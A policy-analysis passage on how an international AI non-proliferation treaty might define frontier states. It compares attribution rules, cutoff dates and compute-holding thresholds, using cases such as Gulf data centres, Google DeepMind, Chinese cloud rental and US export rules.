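Suppose an American company owns a data centre in a Gulf state and rents all of it to a developer from a third country, who uses it to train and run a frontier model. The Gulf state corresponds to State C, the owner's home state to State A, and the developer's to State D. The table also applies the rules to Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American parent company.

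| Rule | The Gulf data centre | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The Gulf state | Mainly the United States, where Google has most of its data centres |
| Incorporation | The developer's home country | The United Kingdom, for the London company |
| Ownership | The United States for the chips; the developer's home country for the model, if its parent is there | The United States |
| Custody | The Gulf state, and any other country with a copy of the weights | Wherever Google keeps copies |
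| Operational control | Divided between all three | The United States in practice, though Britain has authority over the London staff |

Under the location rule, the Gulf state could become a frontier state by hosting American companies' chips, without employing a single AI researcher, and could lose that status if Washington made those companies move the chips home. In November 2026 President Trump announced a move to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. The details remain open, but Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports an estimate by Kenanga Research that about 36 per cent of the largest American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move home.

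Operational control gives three answers because three parties can each block the model's use. The developer holds the credentials that start and stop the model, the American company can lock the developer out, and the Gulf government can cut off the electricity. NATO had similar arrangements for missiles. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* describes a "dual-key" system in Britain, under which the Royal Air Force could turn on a missile but only the US Air Force could arm its warhead. Under the American drafts of 1965 and 1966, a state would have counted as having control only if it could fire without anyone else's permission. By that standard, State D does not control its own developer's model, since the American company can block its use.

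That answer holds only while the developer has no copy of the model elsewhere. Unlike Britain, which could not duplicate an American warhead, a developer that has kept its weights can run the same model on other rented chips. A treaty that relied on a veto by whoever hosts the model would therefore require knowing where every copy was, which brings back the difficulty with custody.

### A London laboratory with an American parent

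Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, a research group based in California. If a treaty assigned companies to states by place of incorporation, DeepMind would give Britain a strong claim to frontier status, even though Google could move the work to California. Assigning companies by ownership is more realistic, because Google pays for the laboratory and supplies its computing power.

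Google DeepMind can use only some of its parent company's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100 equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, but finds that Google rents a large part of this capacity to other firms or uses it for other purposes. Even if Britain could claim the laboratory, it could not necessarily claim Google's chips.

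If the treaty counted the laboratory as American, Britain might be a non-frontier state even though several thousand people in London helped to develop frontier AI. Britain would have to close the laboratory or stop its frontier work if the duty covered everything under British jurisdiction. The treaty would need an exception for facilities owned by a frontier state's company, and a rule about what the staff may do if they leave and start a British firm. No rule based on ownership covers the staff's knowledge, which is harder to attribute to a state than chips are.

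### Chinese developers and rented chips

Chinese companies have made heavy use of chips they do not own. American rules barred sales of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China, but TechSpot explains that operators in permitted countries could still buy them and sell access to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, had held since January 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

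By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Semafor identifies the hardware as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, while TechSpot identifies it as chips from the H100 and A100 families. TechSpot's account is more plausible, since customers who rent abroad have little reason to settle for the weaker chip. Chinese developers later began negotiating for access to Nvidia's newer Rubin systems in South-East Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

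Reuters examined the internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and found about $13.3 billion in AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025, including deposits and loans. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that a Singapore unit of Alibaba appears often in the records, with agreements for computing capacity that run through 2028. A rule based on incorporation could count that unit as Singaporean.

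A disputed case in the Malaysian state of Johor involves an even longer chain of companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre of the Malaysian group YTL. YTL Power denies helping China obtain the chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and American trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The United States has put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist, and Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that another data centre company then dropped it. If the New York Times is right, the chips were linked to Malaysia by the building, to Singapore by the operator's parent and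 to China by the user. An inspector who counted the chips would also need to see the contracts to know whose AI they served.

Analysts also have to choose how to count chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts them by use, adding the chips inside China to those abroad that China can reach remotely. Epoch AI counts the American cloud companies' chips by ownership. Both methods are sensible for their purposes, but a treaty that used one for China and the other for the United States would count some chips twice.

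### The American rule of November 2026

The United States restricted this kind of renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

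"Significant" means more than 12 million on the performance scale used in American export rules, either at one data centre or across several linked data centres that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Roughly 760 H100s would cross this threshold. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need more than fifty years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, concludes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

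The rule has other provisions that bear on attribution:

- If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use.
- Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.
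- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Such shipments require monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

BIS therefore uses location to decide where the risk of diversion is high, and the parent company to decide whose computing power it is. It already applied the parent-company test to direct sales. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) dates that requirement to November 2023 and says it covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they operate, so Alibaba's Cayman registration and Singapore unit make no difference. A treaty could copy this approach, but a treaty body would need access to customer records that BIS can demand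 because it controls the supply of chips.

The rule also gives a reason to treat rented chips as less secure than owned ones. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. A state whose developers depend on rented chips can lose much of its capacity when another government changes a regulation, but the developers keep the models they have already trained. It would therefore be safer to discount rented chips in a test of future capacity than in a test of what a state has already built.

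An earlier American scheme came closer to a full attribution rule. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now formally rescinded, gave many countries a quota of computing power. BIS explained that licensed chips would count against the host country's quota until the company that bought them obtained a special authorisation, and against the company's own quota after that. The most widely trusted companies could place no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside a list of close partners, subject to conditions that BIS published. The scheme also controlled exports of advanced model weights worldwide (Hogan Lovells 2025). The new rule rescinding the scheme removed both the quotas and the weight controls, so American export law now controls chips and customers much more closely than weights.

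A treaty could adapt the quota scheme's default. An illustrative clause, not taken from any published draft, might read: "Computing capacity counts for the Party on whose territory it stands, unless another Party declares that it accepts responsibility for it." Each chip would then count once, and if State A accepted responsibility, State C would not become a frontier state merely because State A's companies had built there. State A might refuse in order to understate its holdings, so the clause would work best if accepting responsibility also brought a benefit, such as a right to inspect the site.

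### Projects that several states share

Some future frontier models may come from several states at once. The memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources but no realistic prospect of reaching the frontier alone, build frontier models together. It projects that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Training a model costs the same however few people use it, so partners can share an expense that none of them could afford alone. The European Union already plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

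The memo, which is not a draft treaty, calls the United States and China "frontier AI states" and raises concerns about states that cannot independently develop, train or modify frontier systems. It also advises the partnership to minimise its use of chips that are in non-member countries or foreign-owned. If a project followed this advice, its AI would count as the partnership's whether the treaty used location or ownership as the test. Neither test would show which member, if any, had become a frontier state.

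An AI project's legal form affects which state it belongs to, if any. Abecassis and colleagues mention CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker, as precedents. Airbus's parent company is registered in the Netherlands and has its main offices in France, and its shareholders include the French, German and Spanish governments. An AI project on that model would belong to the Netherlands under the incorporation rule. CERN is an international organisation with its own legal personality, so a project on its model might belong to no state.

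If the treaty made every member of the group a frontier state, State E could gain that status with a token contribution. It could then leave the project and lawfully build its own models with help from other frontier states. If only the group had the status, the group would have to join the treaty as a party, and its members would remain non-frontier states. They could use the shared model through the group, but taking a copy of the weights home would count as a transfer. Giving the status only to the group seems better because it does not reward token membership, though it gives members less of the independence that the Oxford proposal is meant to secure.

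The NPT's negotiators faced a related question over the proposed NATO nuclear force. The first proposal, in December 1960, was for five American submarines with Polaris missiles. The US president would have kept the decision to fire through coded switches. Selezneva points out that earlier American law had forbidden transfers "to another country", whereas the NPT forbids them "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes alliances and groups of states. A nuclear-weapon state therefore cannot avoid Article I by transferring a weapon to a group it belongs to.

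The United States held that a federated Europe could inherit French or British nuclear status. This reading fits this ban because it treats federation as succession, not transfer. A looser body that only shared weapons would not inherit that status. No European federation has formed, so the American reading is untested.

On that precedent, the bridge powers would gain no frontier status from a partnership, because they would remain separate states with separate foreign policies. Even if they federated, the federation would inherit no status unless one of them was already a frontier state. If Britain counts as a frontier state because of Google DeepMind, it could bring that status into a federation but could not share it with partners in a joint laboratory. Under a treaty with a closed class, the Oxford project would look like joint development by states that had each promised not to develop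 frontier AI, so they would need to negotiate a place for it in the treaty before signing.

A recognised group would also need rules for members that leave. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia could collect the warheads from the other republics and count them. But a member leaving an AI partnership could keep a full copy of the weights while the others kept theirs, so the group would have to store the weights where no single member could copy them.

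## Sorting states by a cutoff date

The NPT's definition would be easy to adapt. An illustrative clause, not taken from any published draft, might read: "A frontier State is one whose developers had completed, before 1 January 2026, a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer belongs to the State where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters." The date is clear, so most disputes would be about whether a State's developers had completed such a run by then.

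Under the EU's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model on this scale, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

The phrase "completed a training run" is ambiguous because developers often keep training a model after the main run. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A state with a few dozen chips could download those weights, train the model for one more day, and announce that its own developer had completed a model above the compute threshold. The clause would therefore have to count only the computation the developer carried out itself.

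### Proving the event years later

Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion. Twenty monitoring stations around the world detected North Korea's small test in 2006, when the network built to police the test ban was only 60 per cent complete. Tibor Tóth, who headed the organisation building the network, gives these figures in a comment printed in Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the test-ban negotiations.

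A training run leaves logs, invoices and electricity bills, but the developer and its suppliers hold them all and may lose or alter them, so outsiders can only estimate how much computation was used. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believes fall below that line but cannot confidently rule out. For some models, it had to infer the computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the line, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An error of that size could put a country in the wrong class, though it hardly matters to a researcher studying trends.

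A model's release is much easier to prove, since customers, journalists and web archives record it. But a model may be released long after it is trained. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and opened it to the public in February 2024, so lawyers could argue about whether it met a January 1, 2024 cutoff. A release test would also miss a developer that kept its best model for its own use. If "release" meant publishing the weights, a state would qualify for the frontier class through an act the treaty is meant to prevent.

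The event could instead be passing a stated evaluation. The advantage is that a developer that kept the weights could repeat the evaluation in front of inspectors in 2030. It would be harder to show that the weights already existed in 2025. A developer can prove this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights file (a short code computed from its contents) before the cutoff, but nobody would have had a reason to do so for a date announced afterwards.

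If the cutoff date is in the past, a model's release is probably the only one of these events that a treaty body could prove to a sceptical government, but it is a poor measure of what a state can do.

### The five states under the clause

State A qualifies easily. State B probably does too, although a country some months behind the leader could miss an early date. State C does not qualify, because the clause assigns each training run to the developer's home country, and C only hosts the buildings. State E does not qualify either, and nothing it achieves after the cutoff can change that, just as India's 1974 test came too late for it to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

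State D is the difficult case. Renting chips abroad does not count against it, but distillation might, because a model that learns from a stronger one needs far less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives DistilBERT as an early example. This small language model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. By using distillation, D's developer could come close to the frontier without crossing 10^25 FLOP.

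Even without distillation, some strong models fall below the threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 among the near-frontier models of its time and estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. If DeepSeek had been China's only developer, China would have been a non-frontier state under this clause. Lowering the threshold would make D a frontier state, along with many countries that have no comparable developer.

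### Real countries at two dates

Epoch AI's list can be used to test the clause on real countries. Four of its models appeared before 1 January 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. All four belong to American companies, if Google DeepMind's work is counted under its parent company's country. By 1 January 2026, three more countries had models above the threshold. China had several, from Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei. France had two from Mistral, and Saudi Arabia had one from its national oil company, Aramco.

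| Threshold | Frontier states on 1 January 2024 | Frontier states on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | United States | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | United States |

The list dates from the middle of 2025, so the right-hand column may miss a country that qualified late that year.

The choice of event could decide whether China meets the earlier date. Zhipu released GLM-4, its first model above the line, on 16 January 2024, sixteen days too late. But it may well have finished training the model in time, since developers usually spend some weeks testing a model before they release it. Only Zhipu's records could settle when training ended, and the Chinese government would have an obvious interest in the answer.

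Saudi Arabia is a likely case of over-inclusion. Epoch AI puts Aramco's model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, barely above the threshold, and marks the estimate as low-precision. Few people would call Saudi Arabia a leading AI developer based on one such model, but the clause would permanently put it in the same class as the United States.

The attribution rule could change the result as well. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, assigns a model to the country of the main organisation behind it, rather than the parent company's country. Under that rule, Britain could claim Gemini Ultra and so qualify under a 2024 cutoff. A much lower threshold would include Britain without the need to settle whether Google's model counts as British. Epoch AI counts 41 British models and 45 from the European Union in its wider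 set, which starts at 10^23 FLOP.

None of the combinations in the table produces a class of just the United States and China, which is perhaps the class most drafters would have in mind. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the later date would produce this class. China would qualify through Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25, and France would fall short with Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25. Both compute figures are low-precision estimates, so the threshold could plausibly misclassify either country. Other governments would also notice that the drafters chose the threshold to single out the United States and China.

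### A past date or a future one

A cutoff date in the future gives every government time to qualify. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100 chips for 90 days, on the assumption used earlier for Grok 4 that the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the chips would cost about $100 million. Many governments could afford that, and renting would be cheaper. The resulting model would not have to be good, because the threshold measures only how much computation the run uses.

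There is some evidence that governments hurry when a deadline approaches. During the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, China and France announced that they needed some final tests, according to *30 years later* (2026), a post by the international physicians' group IPPNW. Johnson writes that France relaxed its position on the treaty's terms once it had obtained the delay it wanted. China and France were hurrying to finish something before a ban, whereas states facing a cutoff date would be hurrying to enter a privileged class. That motive would presumably be stronger, since the privilege would be permanent. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) similarly warns that states which foresee a global prohibition on AI might stockpile computing power in advance to keep an unmonitored capability.

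A past date removes the incentive to rush, as the NPT's did, but it benefits only the states that were already ahead, including any that got there by ignoring risks that made others hold back. The drafters would also know which states a date would admit when they chose it. The United States would have good reason to propose 1 January 2024, for example. China would have no reason to sign a treaty with that date, because China would be promising not to develop what Chinese companies already sell.

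The least bad choice is probably a date shortly before the sponsors publish their draft, which is roughly what the NPT's sponsors did. The date would have to be recent enough to include the states whose membership matters most. The sponsors would need to keep it secret until publication, which would be harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in 1967, because a government that learned the date three months ahead could still complete a qualifying run.

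### Naming the states instead

If the drafters already know which states the clause will admit, they could name them. A named list is the simplest form of the cutoff date test. It fixes the group on the day the text is adopted, so nobody has to prove how much computation a developer used in 2025. Treaties have used such lists for other purposes, though the best-known example in arms control shows that they can cause problems.

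The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, cannot enter into force until the 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. China, Russia and Britain wanted to ensure that the treaty would bind eight states in particular: the five nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The difficulty was requiring those eight to ratify without appearing to single them out.

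Johnson describes the alternatives. Australia suggested that any 60 ratifications should be enough, and Japan suggested 30. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested requiring ratification by every state that had nuclear facilities and no binding duty to forgo nuclear weapons, which came close to naming the eight. Japan and South Africa feared that this would give India, Israel and Pakistan recognised nuclear status, and Israel and India objected to the attention. In May the chairman proposed a list of the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring stations. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network.

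The negotiators eventually settled on a formula that looked neutral. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, a state had to meet three conditions:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, on 18 June 1996. The conference had admitted Israel and other new members the day before.
- It appeared in one of two IAEA lists of countries with nuclear power reactors or research reactors.
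- It had formally taken part in the conference's 1996 session. The negotiators added this condition to keep out Yugoslavia, whose seat was in dispute after the country broke up.

The formula produced a list of 44 states, including all eight that mattered. So the negotiators chose a date, an event and an exception that would give the result they had wanted from the start. A drafter might choose a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same way.

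Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but Tonga is not on the list. The UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty* names nine listed states that have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

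India, one of the states the list was meant to bind, gave the entry-into-force rule as one of its main reasons for blocking agreement in Geneva. Its delegate told the conference that India would not accept wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join.

Johnson argues that the NPT would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968, since China and France stayed out until 1992. It required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. As the date it would take effect approached, the Clinton administration found it easier to win over the US Senate, because the United States would have had no say in running the convention if it stayed out.

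Annex 2 causes delay because it gives each listed state a veto over the treaty's start, which a list of frontier states would not do if it only sorted parties. States would be tempted to use one list for both purposes, since State A would not want to be bound while State B was free. That might be tolerable with two states on the list, because a treaty without either of them would achieve little anyway. But if the list included the four countries from the table, Saudi Arabia could hold up the whole treaty.

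A list also goes out of date. Annex 2 still includes Zaire, which has been the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 1997. The old name does no harm because everyone knows which country it means. An outdated list of frontier states would do more harm because no state could leave the class, just as no state can leave the class of nuclear-weapon states under the NPT.

### The frontier moves

The main objection to any cutoff date, with or without a list, is that the achievement that qualifies a state soon becomes ordinary. Matching a given AI model gets much easier every year, whereas building a nuclear bomb is still hard eighty years after the first one.

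Researchers measure this in two ways, and the results are not interchangeable. The first is the price of running a model that reaches a given score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, found that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year. The rate was 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one case, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed only about 3-fold of it to better algorithms.

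The other measure, which matters more for a clause about training runs, is the computation needed to train a model to a given level. It falls as developers find better algorithms and better data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes it falls about 3-fold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the requirement halves every two months.

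These estimates are weak because the trend lines often rest on a handful of models, since few developers disclose their training compute and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of its method would produce a yearly improvement of about 240 million-fold (5^12).

Small followers may also gain less than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. In one comparison, a modern type of network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from the leaders' growing computing budgets, and a state with few chips could not benefit from all of it. From these results, Epoch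 AI calculates progress of about 2.23-fold a year for models of around 10^23 FLOP, but notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

The next table applies four of these rates to a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in the cutoff year, or about 3,250 H100s running for 90 days. It assumes that each rate stays the same for three years and at every scale, which favors the followers.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Estimate | H100s needed for 90 days, three years later |
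|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI works it out | About 290 |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | About 120 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | About 3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1, for about a day and a half |

Even if the slowest estimated rate held for ten years, a single H100 could by then match the qualifying run in about three months. The NPT, by comparison, has been in force for more than fifty years. The definition would therefore almost certainly go out of date whichever researchers are right about the rate, though the rate affects how soon.

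A state can have a model without training one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a treaty defined the frontier class by what its members could do in 2025, a hobbyist could do the same things at home by 2027.

The problem with a cutoff date depends on why the technology is dangerous. If the danger lies in a fixed capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the class of states set by that date will soon leave out many that have the capability. If the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, the class may include states that have fallen behind and leave out the new leaders.

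### A fixed class with a moving schedule

Defenders of a cutoff date can reply that the treaty could fix the frontier states once, by date or by name, and still update which models it controls. A separate schedule, revised by a treaty body, would define the models that nobody may transfer. An illustrative clause, again not taken from any published draft, might read: "No Party shall transfer a model that meets the criteria in the Schedule. The Council shall review the Schedule every six months."

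The draft by Scher and colleagues includes something similar, but for training rather than transfers. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. The coalition, which would be led by the United States and China, could change both figures after the agreement took effect. Barnett points out that such a threshold has to come down as algorithms improve, or developers will be able to train dangerous models below it.

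Keeping the threshold current would be a serious problem. If the computation needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a threshold that was right in January is about three times too high by July. At MIRI's rate, it is nearly eight times too high. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules of controlled chemicals, yet its parties first added chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. An AI schedule would need a body that could act within weeks, and governments seldom give such bodies that much freedom. Limits on publishing new training methods might slow the fall in required computation, but they would also hinder some ordinary research.

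The treaty body would also have to decide whether the schedule should lower or raise the threshold over time. Lowering it keeps dangerous capabilities under control but eventually covers models that non-frontier states already use. A system that State E's hospitals had bought lawfully could become one that E had promised not to have, so the schedule would need an exemption for existing models. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances avoids this problem and allows last year's models to be transferred, but it is reasonable only if those models are safe to spread.

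A moving schedule improves on a cutoff date alone because it keeps the non-transfer obligation applied to current technology. But it cannot extend that obligation to a latecomer such as State E, so the obligation would still have to bind every party, as it does in the illustrative version above.

The frontier states would also have a commercial interest in the schedule. Their companies sell access to models that a non-frontier state might otherwise build itself, so they could gain from keeping old technology on the list long after it stopped being dangerous.

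## Sorting states by compute holdings

Under a compute holdings test, a party is a frontier state if its AI chips exceed a stated number of H100 equivalents. An illustrative clause, not taken from any published draft, might read: "A frontier State is a Party whose AI chips averaged more than 1 million H100-equivalents over the past year." Averaging over the year would stop a state from borrowing chips for the day of the count. The clause would also need a rule for which chips count as a state's own. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, also sorts parties by a measured quantity. It gives easier terms to developing countries that consume less than a set amount of certain chemicals per person.

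Counting chips requires no evidence about training runs that finished years ago, and it would admit State E to the class once it had grown. A state could also qualify by buying chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 1 million H100s would cost about $31 billion and 100,000 about $3 billion. Housing and powering the chips adds to the cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Huawei's Horinger site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or nearly $80,000 per H100e.

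### Stocks, clusters and factories

A state's total stock of chips limits how much AI it can run at once, so it is the best indicator of dangers that grow with use, such as thousands of copies of a model searching foreign networks for security flaws. It is a poorer indicator of the state's ability to train a large model, because chips in hundreds of scattered rooms cannot easily train one together.

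A state's largest single cluster is a better guide to how big a model it could train quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site led with about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 in Memphis passed it the next month with 100,000, and by June 2025 an Amazon site that Anthropic uses had reached 300,000. Colossus 2 is now the largest, and Horinger in China has just 7 per cent of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which implies about 1.2 million H100e for Colossus 2. A threshold of 100,000 H100e at a single site would exclude Horinger, although China as a whole has many times that number.

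A cluster test also gives states a reason to split their clusters. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that the case for governing AI through chips would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The American rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres as one. A treaty could do the same, but inspectors would then have to know which sites work together.

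Chip-making capacity matters if other countries cut off supplies, but using it as the criterion would produce a strange class of frontier states. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan would qualify first, though most governments do not recognise it as a state. China would probably not qualify. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

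Total stock is therefore the most workable of these measures for sorting states. Chip-making is worth tracking separately, since an export ban cannot keep a state that can make its own chips below the threshold for long.

### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI has counted the world's AI chips in several ways, and the counts give China very different shares.

| What Epoch AI counted | Date | United States | China | Main weakness |
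|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Covers only the sites it could identify |
| Chips, by owner | End of 2025 | Over 70%, in five companies | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Chips, by destination | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Relies on customs records |

The cluster figures come from the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of that database as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing. Yet China's share is largest in this count. The count's early date probably explains some of the gap, since Epoch AI finds that China's share of ownership has fallen over time. But a treaty that set its threshold at 10 per cent of the world's chips could include or exclude China depending on which count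 it used.

Researchers at Oxford counted computing hubs instead of chips. They found AI computing for hire through the public cloud in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The researchers counted 132 hubs, including 27 in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. The EU has the most hubs, but a hub can hold a few hundred chips or a few hundred thousand. The count is useful for identifying countries with no hubs, but it would be a bad basis for defining a frontier class.

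The size of the world's stock is also uncertain. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), puts it at 17.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million is about a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million at the end of 2025.

Measuring compute in H100 equivalents introduces some error. Epoch AI converts chips to this unit by their rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of Chinese computing power. But according to Epoch AI, Chinese chips run on unstable and poorly documented software. A Chinese H100 equivalent therefore probably does less work than an American one.

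### Countries at two thresholds

There is some logic to a threshold of 100,000 H100e. Assuming, as before, that chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a state with that many could match Grok 4's training run in about five months. A state with 1 million would need about two weeks.

| | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In | In, more than ten times over |
| China | In | In, but narrowly without smuggled chips |
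| France, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, UAE | Some are probably in already | In if they build what they have planned |
| State A | In | In |
| State B | In | Probably in |
| State C | In by location, out by ownership | The same, if it hosts enough |
| State D | Out, unless rented chips count | Out, unless it rents on a very large scale |
| State E | Out at signing | Out at signing |

China is close to the higher line. Just over 5 per cent of the world's stock is about 0.9 million H100e on Stanford's total and 1 million on Epoch AI's. Another Epoch AI estimate implies that China made or legally imported about 1.2 million. Counting smuggled chips would put China clearly above the line, so to claim frontier status with confidence, Beijing might have to declare chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law.

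Several other countries probably also meet the lower threshold of 100,000 H100e. If the United States has 72 per cent of 20 million H100e and China has 10 per cent, about 3.6 million are left for everyone else. Those countries could all be below the threshold only if at least 36 of them shared the remainder almost equally. That seems unlikely, because the Oxford count suggests that few countries have much AI hardware.

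More states will probably cross the higher line soon. Epoch AI lists planned sites of 1.1 million H100e in India (for 2027), 1.3 million in France and 5.1 million in South Korea (both for 2028), 2.5 million in the UAE (for 2029) and 1.5 million in Saudi Arabia (for 2030). It estimated most of these figures from announced power supplies, and some of the sites may never open. If half of them open, the frontier class would grow from two states to four or five within a few years, without any of the newcomers having trained a leading model.

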